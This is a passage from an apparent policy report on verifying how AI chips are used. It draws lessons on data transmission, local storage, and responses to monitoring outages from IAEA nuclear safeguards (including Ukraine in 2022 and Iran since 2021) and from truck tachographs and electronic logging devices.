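The most private option is to analyze the readings on site and send a report only if they show something that matters, such as a training run above 10^25 operations. The site would still need to send a regular signal that the monitor was working. The report would disclose roughly when the operator crossed the threshold. A weekly yes or no would hide the exact day but could delay the report by up to a week.

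The verifier then depends entirely on the software that does the analysis. Rahman and Tajdari warn that an operator could replace their classifier with one that labels everything as inference, so the chip or monitoring device would have to attest to the software it runs. Someone also has to choose how sensitive the classifier should be. A regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would want to avoid accusing legitimate customers.

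If a site sends only a "no" each week and deletes the original readings, the verifier can't check those answers again with a better method. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, classifiers that had missed a new disguise recognized it reliably once trained on examples of it. A verifier with the original readings could apply the improved classifier to last year's work.

The operator could therefore send the weekly answers and daily hashes immediately and release the readings after 90 days. If it answered "no" in March and the readings it released in June showed a large run, the verifier would hold signed evidence that the March answer was wrong.

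## Remote data transmission and inspector collection at nuclear facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been weighing remote transmission of monitoring data against collection by inspectors since the 1990s. Under its safeguards, the agency checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It has too few inspectors to watch every reactor, so it installs unattended monitoring systems of cameras, seals and radiation detectors that keep recording when no inspector is there. Inspectors collect the stored data when they visit. Some sites also use what the IAEA calls remote data transmission, in which the equipment sends encrypted data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office.

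The equipment is meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on what they established earlier. If they counted the fuel in a storage pond in March and the record shows that nothing has left since, they may not have to count it again in June.

### From the reactor core to the inspector's screen

Operators of CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, replace fuel several times a day, too often for an inspector to watch each replacement. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes how the IAEA's equipment tracks the fuel instead.

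A used fuel bundle gives off neutrons and gamma rays. It passes a series of detectors on its way from the core to the storage pond, and the order in which their readings rise shows which way it is going. A typical CANDU reactor has around 20 sensors. A camera near the pond takes a picture at a fixed interval, anywhere from one second to ten minutes or more. If the radiation readings jump, an inspector can look at the pictures from around that time to see what happened.

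The equipment encrypts and stores the readings and pictures, and either a network or an inspector carries them to the agency. Software picks out the pictures that show movement, and an inspector checks whether they fit the work the operator declared.

After about five years in the pond, the fuel goes into a cask for transport to longer-term storage. A neutron detector mounted on the cask checks that nobody alters the contents on the way. It can run on batteries for up to eight weeks and keeps its data on board. At the storage site, a gamma detector and cameras record the transfer of the fuel into a silo. To divert a bundle undetected, an operator would have to fool several devices and make the false records agree with one another.

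Seals cover some of the places that cameras miss. One electronic type sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fiber and records when anyone opens or closes the loop. Operators may open some of these seals themselves without waiting for an inspector. The inspector later compares the recorded times with what the operator declared.

The agency can take pictures less often where material is hard to move. In a storage area, the operator would need a crane to move the material, so a camera can catch suspicious activity even with long gaps between pictures. Enrichment plants need more frequent pictures.

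### How much equipment the IAEA runs

In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of cameras has hardly changed in a decade. In 2016, Fournier counted over 1,400, along with around 160 unattended radiation-monitoring systems with a total of 700 detectors and sensors.

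Even 1,400 cameras would give the IAEA about 200,000 new pictures a day if each took one every ten minutes. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that it has authorized image-recognition software at seven facilities in Canada, and that the software substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on review.

The same report puts the reliability of the agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended equipment above 99.9%, measured as the share of uses without a system failure. The agency credits backup components and preventive maintenance. A verifier of AI chips would have to track far more devices. The example cluster alone has about 70 times as many chips as the IAEA has cameras, and if 0.1% of those chips failed to report, the verifier would have to find out why for 100 chips.

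Remote transmission continues to spread. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved its routine use at reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The agency also relies on it at the central spent fuel store at Chornobyl and plans to use it at a fuel plant under construction in Japan. According to Fournier, equipment at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant sends data in real time over a dedicated network, but only to an IAEA inspection center on the site.

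### How soon the IAEA wants to know

The IAEA's timeliness goals set the longest acceptable time between the diversion of material and its detection. They depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as a pure compound such as an oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
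| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium still in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Inspectors have more time to detect the diversion of spent fuel because a state would first have to chemically separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

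These goals don't guarantee a warning before the material is ready. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could in principle finish converting it two or three weeks before a monthly deadline. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary plant, so in many countries conversion would take longer.

The time allowed under each goal has to cover both the wait for data and the review. If someone removed spent fuel the day after inspectors collected the camera data, and the inspectors came back three months later, they would reach the deadline before looking at any pictures of the removal. With remote transmission, a reviewer could have the pictures within a day and most of the three months to resolve anything odd.

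The IAEA now also considers a state's whole nuclear industry. It estimates how long each possible route to weapons material would take, and classes up to two years as near term and five years or more as long term. It checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often. By June 2025, it had used this method to develop or update plans for 45 states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity (IAEA). The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all the states in the program.

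### What the field trials found

In the 1990s, Germany's support program for the IAEA tested remote data transmission at Ahaus, a commercial dry store for spent fuel. The test primarily required authentic data to reach Vienna without loss. Low cost was desirable but secondary. The engineers had to deal with unreliable systems, large volumes of data and delays in sending images.

*Remote monitoring field trial* (Pöllänen, Ilander and colleagues, 1999) describes six months of tests at an automatic station on the roof of the Finnish nuclear regulator's headquarters. The station filtered air and measured the radioactivity of what it caught. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, added a camera, a motion detector and door switches.

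The radiation, weather and operating data came to about 110 megabytes a month, almost all of it minute-by-minute readings from two detectors. Sending that much at 33.6 kilobits a second, a common modem speed at the time, would have taken over seven hours. The modem links were one of the trial's main problems, and Pöllänen and colleagues concluded that telephone lines would not be adequate for every system. The internet would be cheap where it was available. They considered dedicated satellite links the best solution, but possibly an expensive one.

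A 10-gigabit link could now carry the station's monthly data in about a tenth of a second. Other faults from the trial could still happen today. A failing power unit in one instrument randomly stopped its measurements, and many were lost before staff found the cause. When the electricity failed, the backup generator didn't start, and a detector stayed cool only because it was a working day and someone acted quickly. The camera's clock could also drift from that of the computer collecting its images.

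The trial included one staged attack. While staff were demonstrating the system to the IAEA in Vienna, an intruder entered the room in Helsinki, opened the air sampler and placed a small radioactive source near the detectors. The Finnish staff in Vienna didn't know when this would happen. The detectors registered the radiation and identified the source as cobalt-60, while the door switch, motion detector and camera recorded the intrusion. The records from these instruments corroborated one another, much as those from a radiation detector and a camera do at a reactor. But the intruder wasn't trying to defeat the monitoring equipment, and Pöllänen and colleagues say they couldn't comprehensively assess its vulnerabilities.

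At the Monju reactor in Japan, engineers added remote transmission to equipment that inspectors had previously read on site. *Implementation of remove monitoring in facilities under safeguards with unattended systems*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, explains that earlier designs had built transmission into the data-collection equipment, which made the equipment more complex and meant that a fault in the link could destroy the record. At Monju, the link was separate, so the five radiation-monitoring systems, the cameras and the seals recorded as before, and an inspector could still collect the data if the link failed.

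This is the store-and-forward approach that AI chips could also use.

### What one failure can hide

A local copy doesn't help if the detector itself has failed. The verifier then needs to learn of the failure quickly, and the delay depends on how often the equipment reports. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) examines this problem for uranium enrichment plants, where the material arrives and leaves in large cylinders.

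The largest of the three model plants handles 4,932 cylinders of feed, product and waste a year. If the monitoring fails completely and the agency finds out at the next transmission, it misses about 96 cylinders when transmissions are weekly and about 410 when they are monthly.

The weekly figure includes 19 cylinders of enriched product. At this plant, each holds about nine-tenths of a significant quantity, the IAEA's term for roughly enough material to make one nuclear weapon. The product would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon. One failure could therefore leave about 17 significant quantities unverified with weekly reports, and over 70 with monthly ones.

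The IAEA claims two benefits for remote transmission: it gives quick notice of faults, and inspectors no longer have to fetch the data. A short daily signal that the equipment is working would be almost as good as a full upload for finding faults.

### Consent to transmission

The IAEA needs the host state's cooperation to transmit data from its cameras to Vienna. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had in force an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and access. The protocol's standard text requires the state to permit unattended transmission from the agency's devices, but also provides for consultation and for protecting commercially sensitive information. The IAEA says it still agrees practical arrangements with states in advance.

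Smartt's 2022 review for Sandia, *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards*, lists some governments' reluctance among the challenges to wider use of remote transmission, along with data security and the need for reliable power and communications. It also finds that remote transmission has grown rapidly because it saves inspectors time and money.

Part of the hesitancy probably comes from the concerns that Boyer and colleagues attribute to operators. A continuous record of how much uranium flows through an enrichment plant could reveal how well its centrifuges perform. Operators might also object if the IAEA received more current data about a plant than they had. And a state can't check what an encrypted stream contains unless the agency shares the key, whereas it knows which files a visiting inspector takes and on what day.

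Boyer and colleagues suggest sending the IAEA in Vienna only a colored status light each day, with the detailed data following less often. Green would mean that everything is working. Yellow would mean a partial failure that still leaves enough data for a conclusion. Orange would mean the total loss of data on one or two of the three streams of material (feed, product and waste). Red would mean that the agency could no longer verify any of the streams. The verifier would have to trust the light until it saw the detailed data, as it would with weekly answers from an AI operator.

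In return for accepting remote transmission, states get fewer visits to facilities where the equipment works, which reduces disruption for operators and radiation doses for inspectors. Transmission may also become harder to refuse. Smartt expects that without it, inspectors will struggle to keep up with the growing number of casks in dry storage, and that small modular reactors in remote places may depend heavily on it.

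### Why inspectors still travel

The IAEA reports that it carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, and nearly as many in 2025. Remote transmission has replaced one part of these visits, data collection.

Inspectors must do much of the remaining work in person. They take samples for laboratory analysis, check that a plant matches its declared design, repair equipment and look for tampering. They also used to bring thousands of metal seals back to Vienna each year to confirm that they were genuine. The agency is gradually replacing these seals with a type that inspectors can verify on the spot.

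Boyer and colleagues estimated that, under the standard approach, inspectors at their largest model plant would need 356 laboratory samples a year for a 50% chance of detecting a diversion. With an automatic enrichment monitor and data from the operator's own scales, they would need 58. Boyer and colleagues argue that the number could fall to 11 if the automatic system measured all the material passing through, since the samples would then matter less. Inspectors could collect those 11 samples during four to seven unannounced visits a year, and check the monitoring equipment while they were there. The estimates are for instruments that were still in development in 2010, and Boyer and colleagues say that more analysis is needed to show whether the savings would be real.

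*Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring* (Jarman and Smith, 2016) compares how the chance of detection grows over time with inspector visits and with automatic monitoring, and shows that the chances are fairly easy to combine. In the simplest case, the two methods succeed or fail independently. Suppose monitoring has a 50% chance of catching a diversion within a month and visits have a 20% chance. Together they have a 60% chance, because the diversion escapes both 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. A visit that includes a check of the monitor should do better than that against an operator who has tampered with it.

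### Enrichment plants and AI clusters

Enrichment plants are probably the nuclear facilities most similar to AI clusters. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, just as the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. In both cases, adding machines shortens the time needed to make the forbidden product.

Boyer and colleagues concluded that unannounced inspections can reliably detect production of highly enriched uranium only if the plant would need about 20 to 30 days to make one significant quantity. That is likely only in small plants, so they recommend unattended monitoring for large ones. By this standard, the example cluster resembles a small plant, since it needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. If inspectors made seven visits a year at random times, the chance of at least one falling during such a run would be 43%, compared with 4% for the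 two-day run on Colossus 2. The nuclear experience therefore supports continuous monitoring of the largest clusters, with visits mainly to check the equipment.

The comparison is weaker on what happens after a violation. Diverted low-enriched uranium takes months of further work before it can be used in a weapon, and the one-year detection goal is based on that delay. A finished model needs no conversion, so a timeliness goal for AI would have to be based on the length of the training run.

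Nuclear material leaves more physical evidence than computation does. If a camera at a fuel pond fails for a month, inspectors can count the fuel again and take environmental samples, which may show traces of undeclared work. A chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterward as one used to answer customers' questions. If the operator deletes the model weights, the usage log may be the only evidence left. Losing a log therefore does more damage than losing the same period of pond video, so a second copy outside the operator's control is more useful for logs than for video.

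Nuclear accounting is inexact, though. Boyer and colleagues assume a measurement uncertainty of 0.2%, which in their largest plant comes to 236 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, or about three significant quantities. This is why the agency doesn't rely on the accounts alone. If a verifier could account for the example cluster's work to within 0.2%, the unexplained part would be about 2 × 10^23 operations a month, less than it took to train GPT-3. Today's counters measure useful computation far less accurately than that.

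A related IAEA instrument calculates a research reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its cooling water. If the result is higher than the operator declared, the reactor may have produced plutonium. A power meter at a data center can similarly show more computing than the operator declared. But extra power use at a data center is less suspicious than extra heat from a reactor, because the data center may simply have had more customers.

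The IAEA also chooses and seals many of its own instruments and places them around the operator's process, whereas in Shavit's scheme the monitored chip writes the log. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probes are closer to the nuclear model, and a suspicious state may find them easier to trust than a rival's firmware.

Safeguards offer less of a precedent for monitoring the United States and China, the two countries an AI agreement would most need to cover. As recognized nuclear-weapon states, both accept IAEA safeguards under voluntary agreements, which apply only to civilian facilities they put forward.

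## When collection is cut off: Ukraine in 2022 and Iran since 2021

In 2022, the war repeatedly cut the links that carried safeguards data from Ukraine to the IAEA. The agency eventually recovered all the data its equipment had stored. In Iran, the agency's cameras continued recording for more than a year after February 2021, but the government kept the recordings.

### How the Ukrainian links failed and returned

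Before the war, IAEA equipment at every Ukrainian nuclear power plant sent data to Vienna in real time. Russian forces seized the closed Chornobyl plant on 24 February 2022 and Zaporizhzhya, the country's largest, on 4 March.

Monitoring equipment at Chornobyl stopped transmitting data on 27 February, according to the IAEA's April summary, *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022). The agency announced this on 8 March, according to Al Arabiya's *IAEA says loses contact with Chernobyl nuclear data systems* (2022). A day later, its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Zaporizhzhya had also stopped transmitting. In the IAEA's *Update 16* (2022), he said the equipment was designed to store data locally, but it was uncertain how much it could store or whether it still worked.

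Chornobyl had just lost its connection to the electricity grid. Its backup generators had fuel for two days, according to the IAEA's *Update 17* (2022). The agency still couldn't reach its equipment at either plant.

Zaporizhzhya was back online around 11 March, but Chornobyl took much longer. Grid power returned there on 14 March, and the Russian forces left on 31 March. IAEA inspectors arrived on 26 April and spent two days verifying the nuclear material, while technicians upgraded the equipment and installed satellite links. The IAEA's *Update 74* (2022) reports that the agency fully recovered the data from all its unattended monitoring systems at the site, so the equipment seems to have kept recording through the power cut.

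Zaporizhzhya lost its link twice more that summer:

| Site | Link lost | Link restored | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chornobyl | 27 February | Partly in late April, fully by 9 May | About two months |
| Zaporizhzhya | Early March | About 11 March | Several days |
| Zaporizhzhya | 30 May | 12 June | 13 days |
| Zaporizhzhya | 25 June | 1 July | 6 days |

Energoatom, the Ukrainian company that runs the plant, blamed the last of these losses on the occupying forces, saying they had cut off every Ukrainian mobile operator in the nearby town of Enerhodar, including Vodafone, which carried the IAEA's data under contract (Energoatom's *The connection between Zaporizhia NPP and IAEA is restored* (2022)). The agency apparently had no independent backup channel.

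Energoatom said that the plant's protected servers had kept all the data during the interruption that began on 30 May and sent them to the IAEA once the link returned (Interfax, *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption*, 2022). The IAEA downloaded the stored camera images so that inspectors could confirm that they hadn't lost continuity of knowledge. That September, the agency told its Board of Governors that it had ultimately recovered all safeguards data from both sites (IAEA, *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine*, 2022).

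Local storage worked in Ukraine partly because the people running the plants wanted the data to reach the IAEA in Vienna. Energoatom repaired the connection itself, even though Russian troops controlled the site.

### What the recovered data could not replace

Inspectors still needed to visit even when they had a complete set of recordings. The operator had refueled two reactors at Zaporizhzhya, and inspectors had to verify the nuclear material in them before the reactors could restart. The agency allows at most 12 to 14 months between such checks. The operator left both reactors open for the inspectors, but they couldn't reach the plant until the start of September, after the deadline had passed.

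The April visit to Chornobyl was enough by itself to restore continuity of knowledge, because the inspectors could verify the material directly. Even if the equipment had stopped recording in March, they could have established that the fuel was there. A verifier of AI chips could not make up for missing usage logs by inspecting the chips later.

### Iran keeps the recordings

Iran had accepted extra monitoring under its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and on 23 February 2021 Iran ended the extra access. Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA had reached a temporary understanding, initially for three months, that the agency's equipment would keep recording and Iran would store the results. Iranian officials said they would release the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions and erase them if it didn't.

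In May, the two sides extended the understanding by a month. The equipment still needed maintenance, and its storage would eventually fill up. In September, Grossi told the Board that Iran's failure to answer requests for access was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge, as quoted by Crisis Group. He had just returned from Tehran, where Iran had agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the storage media. The used media would stay in Iran under both sides' seals. Western governments then dropped a planned resolution criticizing Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*.

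In June 2022, the Board passed a resolution criticizing Iran for failing to explain uranium traces. Iran responded by having 27 of the agency's cameras taken down. Grossi warned that if they weren't working again within three or four weeks, the agency would no longer be able to piece together what had happened.

By then Iran held more than 15 months of recordings, and it is not known to have handed them over. The IAEA later concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

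This loss was serious but limited. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, because Iran's basic safeguards agreement required it. But they couldn't tell how many centrifuges Iran's workshops had made, or whether some had gone to a site they didn't know about. The recordings might have settled both questions if Iran had released them, although they wouldn't have covered the period after the cameras came down.

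### Access since the attacks of June 2025

Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined the attacks. The agency still hasn't seen the plant. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, it told member states that it didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

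Access elsewhere recovered for a time. The IAEA's (2025) November statement to the Board reported that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks hadn't hit. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. Inspectors verified material at the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls this the only visit to Iran since the June 2025 strikes, which contradicts the IAEA's November statement. It may have been the only visit since the second war began.

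On 18 November 2026 Grossi said that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge for about 18 months on the enriched uranium at the sites attacked in June 2025, including uranium enriched to 60%. The agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). This gap is far more serious than the one over centrifuge parts. JNS reports that the stock of 60% uranium is 972 pounds, or about 440 kilograms, and is a short technical step from weapons grade. That figure presumably dates from before the attacks, because Iran has since given the agency no information about its nuclear material except at Bushehr.

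Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and the United States has met its demands. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

Grossi had said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. With no inspectors at the sites, he was presumably relying on satellite images and similar evidence. Satellites can show construction at a bombed plant much better than they can show where a few hundred kilograms of uranium have gone. Similarly, a satellite image of a data center might show that the cooling was running but not what the chips were computing.

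### Would upload have helped in Iran?

Continuous upload would not have secured the 15 months of recordings that Iran withheld. Iran decided in February 2021 to stop the agency from seeing this information, and a government that can keep inspectors away from a camera can also disconnect it. Iran would probably have cut any link on 23 February. The agency would have known at once that it had lost the data, but Iran had announced the change anyway.

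Continuous upload protects all logs sent before the cutoff. If inspectors collect logs once a month and a government bars them at a random time, they lose an average of 15 days of existing logs, and up to 30 days if the ban comes just before a visit. Uploading every minute reduces that loss to about a minute of logs.

Those last few weeks could matter a great deal in AI. Suppose the operator of the example cluster breaks off an agreement 20 days into a forbidden run, and the last monthly visit was just before the run began. A verifier relying on visits has no record of the run. A verifier that received uploads knows that the cluster has done about 7 × 10^25 operations and could reach 10^26 in nine more days. It also has signed evidence to show other governments, which the operator can't destroy or take back.

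Storing the recordings on site also gave Iran leverage. It could offer them in exchange for sanctions relief because it had the only copies, which it could not have done if the data had already been sent to the IAEA in Vienna.

An intermediate arrangement might have suited the 2021 understanding better. Iran could have sent encrypted recordings to Vienna and given the key to a neutral country, which would release it when the United States lifted sanctions. This would have prevented the agency from watching the recordings early and Iran from erasing them. Iran might well have refused, since the threat to erase the recordings was part of its leverage. But an AI chip operator that mainly wants to keep its secrets for a few months would have less reason to object.

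### Enough local storage for a long outage

The Chornobyl outage helps show how much data an AI chip should store. Under the 24-hour storage default of NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, nearly all the readings from two months without transmission would have been lost.

Storing more would take little space. At fifty readings a minute and 16 bytes each, a chip produces about 1.15 megabytes a day, which comes to 69 megabytes in two months and about 420 in a year. Taking all fifty readings every second would need about 4 gigabytes per chip for two months. The storage should keep its contents without power, and the equipment should have a battery if it must keep recording while the chips are off.

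The link also needs spare capacity to catch up. After 60 days, the example cluster would have a backlog of 6.9 terabytes. Its normal reports take up about 11 megabits a second, so a link of exactly that speed would never clear the backlog. A 100-megabit link would clear it in about a week while also carrying new reports, and a 10-gigabit link would do so in less than two hours.

A second channel would make long outages less likely, as long as it doesn't depend on the same company or cable as the first. The satellite links at Chornobyl helped restore transmission, but by early July the IAEA was again losing part of the site's data. A site with two links therefore still needs the local buffer.

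Storing logs locally doesn't help if the operator refuses to release them, so the verifier also needs its own copies. Full readings would be the most useful. If the operator won't share those, daily hashes would at least stop it from rewriting earlier logs undetected during a dispute. Hashes would not have helped the IAEA learn what was on Iran's recordings.

### An agreed response to silence

Neither case had a fixed timetable for what should happen after the data stopped. In Ukraine, the agency spent weeks waiting for safe access and then sent people to repair the equipment. In Iran, it negotiated, and member states argued over resolutions while the gap in the data grew. These responses were slow even for nuclear material and would be far too slow for most training runs.

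An agreement on AI chips could specify in advance what happens when usage data stops arriving. The operator might have one day to explain the interruption and switch to a backup channel, then three days to admit inspectors. If the inspectors couldn't get in, the matter would go straight to the governments concerned. Remote data lets a verifier make fewer visits, so the verifier would have to keep enough inspectors in reserve to visit more often when a link failed.

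The agreement could also have the verifier assume that the chips spent the whole outage on a single training run until the operator produced its stored logs. After 29 days without data from the example cluster, the assumed total would be 10^26 operations. Genuine logs would replace that total with the real one, so a compliant operator would want to preserve and release them. Iran had the opposite incentive because its recordings were more valuable as something to bargain with.

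The requirement to verify the refueled reactors at Zaporizhzhya before restarting them is a useful precedent. An operator that had sent no logs for a month could similarly have to keep large groups of chips disconnected from one another until inspectors had checked its logs. Shavit's strict design goes further, since unacknowledged chips stop automatically, but it would shut down a data center throughout an outage like Chornobyl's.

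An automatic limit may still be necessary for the largest clusters, because inspectors arriving on the third day would be too late to stop a two-day run on Colossus 2.

A written timetable doesn't compel a state to cooperate. Iran answered the June 2022 resolution by removing cameras, so pressure over missing data can make the gap larger. Other governments can still prepare their own response, such as ending chip exports or resuming training they had paused. They could act sooner if they had agreed beforehand how many days without data would justify a response.

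## Remote and physical download from recorders in vehicles

Iran could withhold its recordings because nobody outside the country could make it hand them over. A trucking company is much less able to refuse, because the police can take its trucks off the road. Lawmakers have therefore been able to set detailed rules on who may read a vehicle's recorder, how often and by what means. In the European Union, tachographs record the hours of truck and bus drivers. Most American truckers must use electronic logging devices (ELDs) for the same purpose. Crash recorders in cars keep a few seconds of data from around a collision.

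### What a tachograph keeps and who can read it

EU drivers may normally drive for nine hours a day and must take a break after four and a half hours of driving, under rules also found in the Laws of Gibraltar's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006). The tachograph shows whether they comply. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), as amended up to the end of 2024, it records the vehicle's speed and distance, the driver's identity and activity, and anything abnormal in its own operation. The regulation distinguishes an "event", which may result from attempted fraud, from a "fault", which may result from a breakdown.

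The tachograph stores little location data. It records the truck's position at the start and end of the working day, at border crossings, when the driver loads or unloads, and after every three hours of driving. It may hold other positions briefly for its own calculations, but no user can see them, and it must then delete them. It therefore has no minute-by-minute track of the truck that anyone could demand.

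Smart cards control access. A driver card identifies the driver and stores their hours. A company card opens only the data the company has locked as its own, so the next firm to use the truck can't read that data. Officials have control cards that open everything, and approved workshops have cards for testing and calibration.

The company has to copy the data regularly. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 581/2010* (2010) sets the longest permitted intervals at 28 days for a driver card and 90 days for the vehicle unit, the main part of the tachograph. Its preamble counts only days with recorded activity, so a driver who works five days a week takes more than five weeks to reach 28 days, and a truck used five days a week takes 18 weeks to reach 90. The company does not have to copy the detailed speed data, which the tachograph keeps for each second of roughly the last 24 hours of driving.

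To download by hand, an employee puts the company card in the tachograph and connects a computer or a storage key. To download remotely, the company keeps the card in a reader at the office. The card and the tachograph authenticate each other over a mobile connection, and the truck then sends its files from wherever it is. With either method, the copy carries a digital signature and the original stays in the tachograph.

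All these files go to the company, which must keep them for at least a year and check its drivers' hours. The government sees them only when it inspects. EU countries must check at least 3% of drivers' working days. At least half of the days checked must be checked at company premises and at least 30% at the roadside.

### The message to the roadside

Trucks registered since June 2019 have tachographs that can also answer a short-range radio request while the truck is moving. The tachograph doesn't broadcast; the officials' equipment has to ask first. Article 9 of the regulation limits the reply to these items:

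- the registration number and the speed the tachograph has recorded
- the latest attempt to breach its security, and the longest interruption of its power
- sensor faults, errors in the motion data, and conflicts between different measurements of motion
- driving without a valid card, and putting a card in while driving
- adjustments to the clock, and calibration data, including the dates of the last two calibrations
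- driving for longer than the maximum time.

Most of these items are about the condition of the recorder. For example, a magnet beside the motion sensor can make a moving truck look parked. The satellite receiver will still detect movement, and the tachograph will record the conflict. The list doesn't include the driver's name, the route or the history of rest periods.

Officials may keep the message only while they carry out the roadside check, and must delete it within three hours of receiving it unless it points to possible manipulation or misuse. If they stop the truck and can't confirm the suspicion, they must delete that message too. They may use the data only to enforce the tachograph rules, and may share it only with other authorities that control driving hours or with a court in an ongoing case.

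The regulation forbids automatic fines based on the message, and an official may use it only to decide whether to check the truck. This restriction makes sense because most of the items can have innocent causes. A long power interruption may mean that someone disconnected the tachograph to hide a journey, or that a mechanic changed the battery. Even the flag for excessive driving isn't conclusive, since a driver may drive for ten hours twice a week and may sometimes exceed that limit to reach a safe stopping place. The official needs the full record to tell whether there was a violation.

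Officials can still stop trucks at random, even when the message shows no problems. That matters if somebody finds a way to forge the message. EU countries have had to give their officials the reading equipment since August 2024, but only "to an appropriate extent", so in practice each country decides how many officials can use it.

### American logs, sent on request

An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to a truck's engine and records driving time automatically. It records the time, location and distance driven whenever the driver's status changes, and every hour while the truck is moving. During working hours, the location is accurate to about a mile. The trucking company keeps the records for six months. Many companies choose devices that send them data continuously, but no device streams data to the regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA).

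An official who stops a truck can ask for the records from that day and the previous seven days. According to FMCSA, some devices send them by web service or email, while others use a USB drive or Bluetooth.

FMCSA's *ELD Data Transfer Requirements* says that in a web service transfer, the agency's server checks that the device is certified, then checks the file for errors and passes it to the official. The USB method is closer to on-site retrieval. The official plugs in an encrypted drive and unlocks it, the driver starts the transfer, and the official then moves the drive to a separate computer, which checks the file. Bluetooth counts as a local method, but according to *ELD Data Transfer Requirements*, it only lets the device use the official's internet connection to reach the web service. USB is therefore the only one of the four methods that works without internet. If every method fails,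 the driver can show the official the screen or a printout.

*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that truckers broke the hours rules less often after the electronic logging mandate took effect in December 2017, especially at small companies, which had mostly used paper logs. But crashes did not fall, and inspectors caught drivers at small companies speeding and driving unsafely more often. Drivers who could no longer hide extra hours seem to have tried to cover the same distance in less time. An AI operator might similarly respond to a log that counts only one kind of computing by moving its work to another kind.

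### The 2016 privacy ruling

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, a truckers' group, argued that the mandate violated the Fourth Amendment, among other objections. The Seventh Circuit upheld the mandate in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2016). The same court decided the Naperville smart-meter case two years later.

The court held that even if using an ELD counts as a search, a question it left open, the search falls under an exception for closely regulated industries. The government may inspect such a business without a warrant if it has a substantial interest in doing so, if requiring a warrant would make the inspections ineffective, and if the rules limit inspectors enough to substitute for a warrant. The court found that the mandate met all three conditions. Drivers had found paper logs easy to falsify, and the new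 rules restricted both what the devices recorded and how officials could use it.

The same court had struck down an earlier version of the mandate in 2011 because FMCSA had not addressed the risk that employers would use the devices to harass drivers. That risk came from employers receiving the data all day, rather than from officials seeing eight days of it at a roadside stop.

AI data centers might not fit the exception for closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and declined to add hotels. The Seventh Circuit included trucking, but trucking has a long history of close regulation that data centers don't yet have.

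### How companies faked the logs

The recorder has been the weak point of the American system. Under the 2015 rule (Federal Register, 2015), an ELD's supplier registers it and certifies that it meets the specification. FMCSA published test procedures in its *Electronic Logging Device (ELD) Test Plan and Procedures* (2017), but using them is optional.

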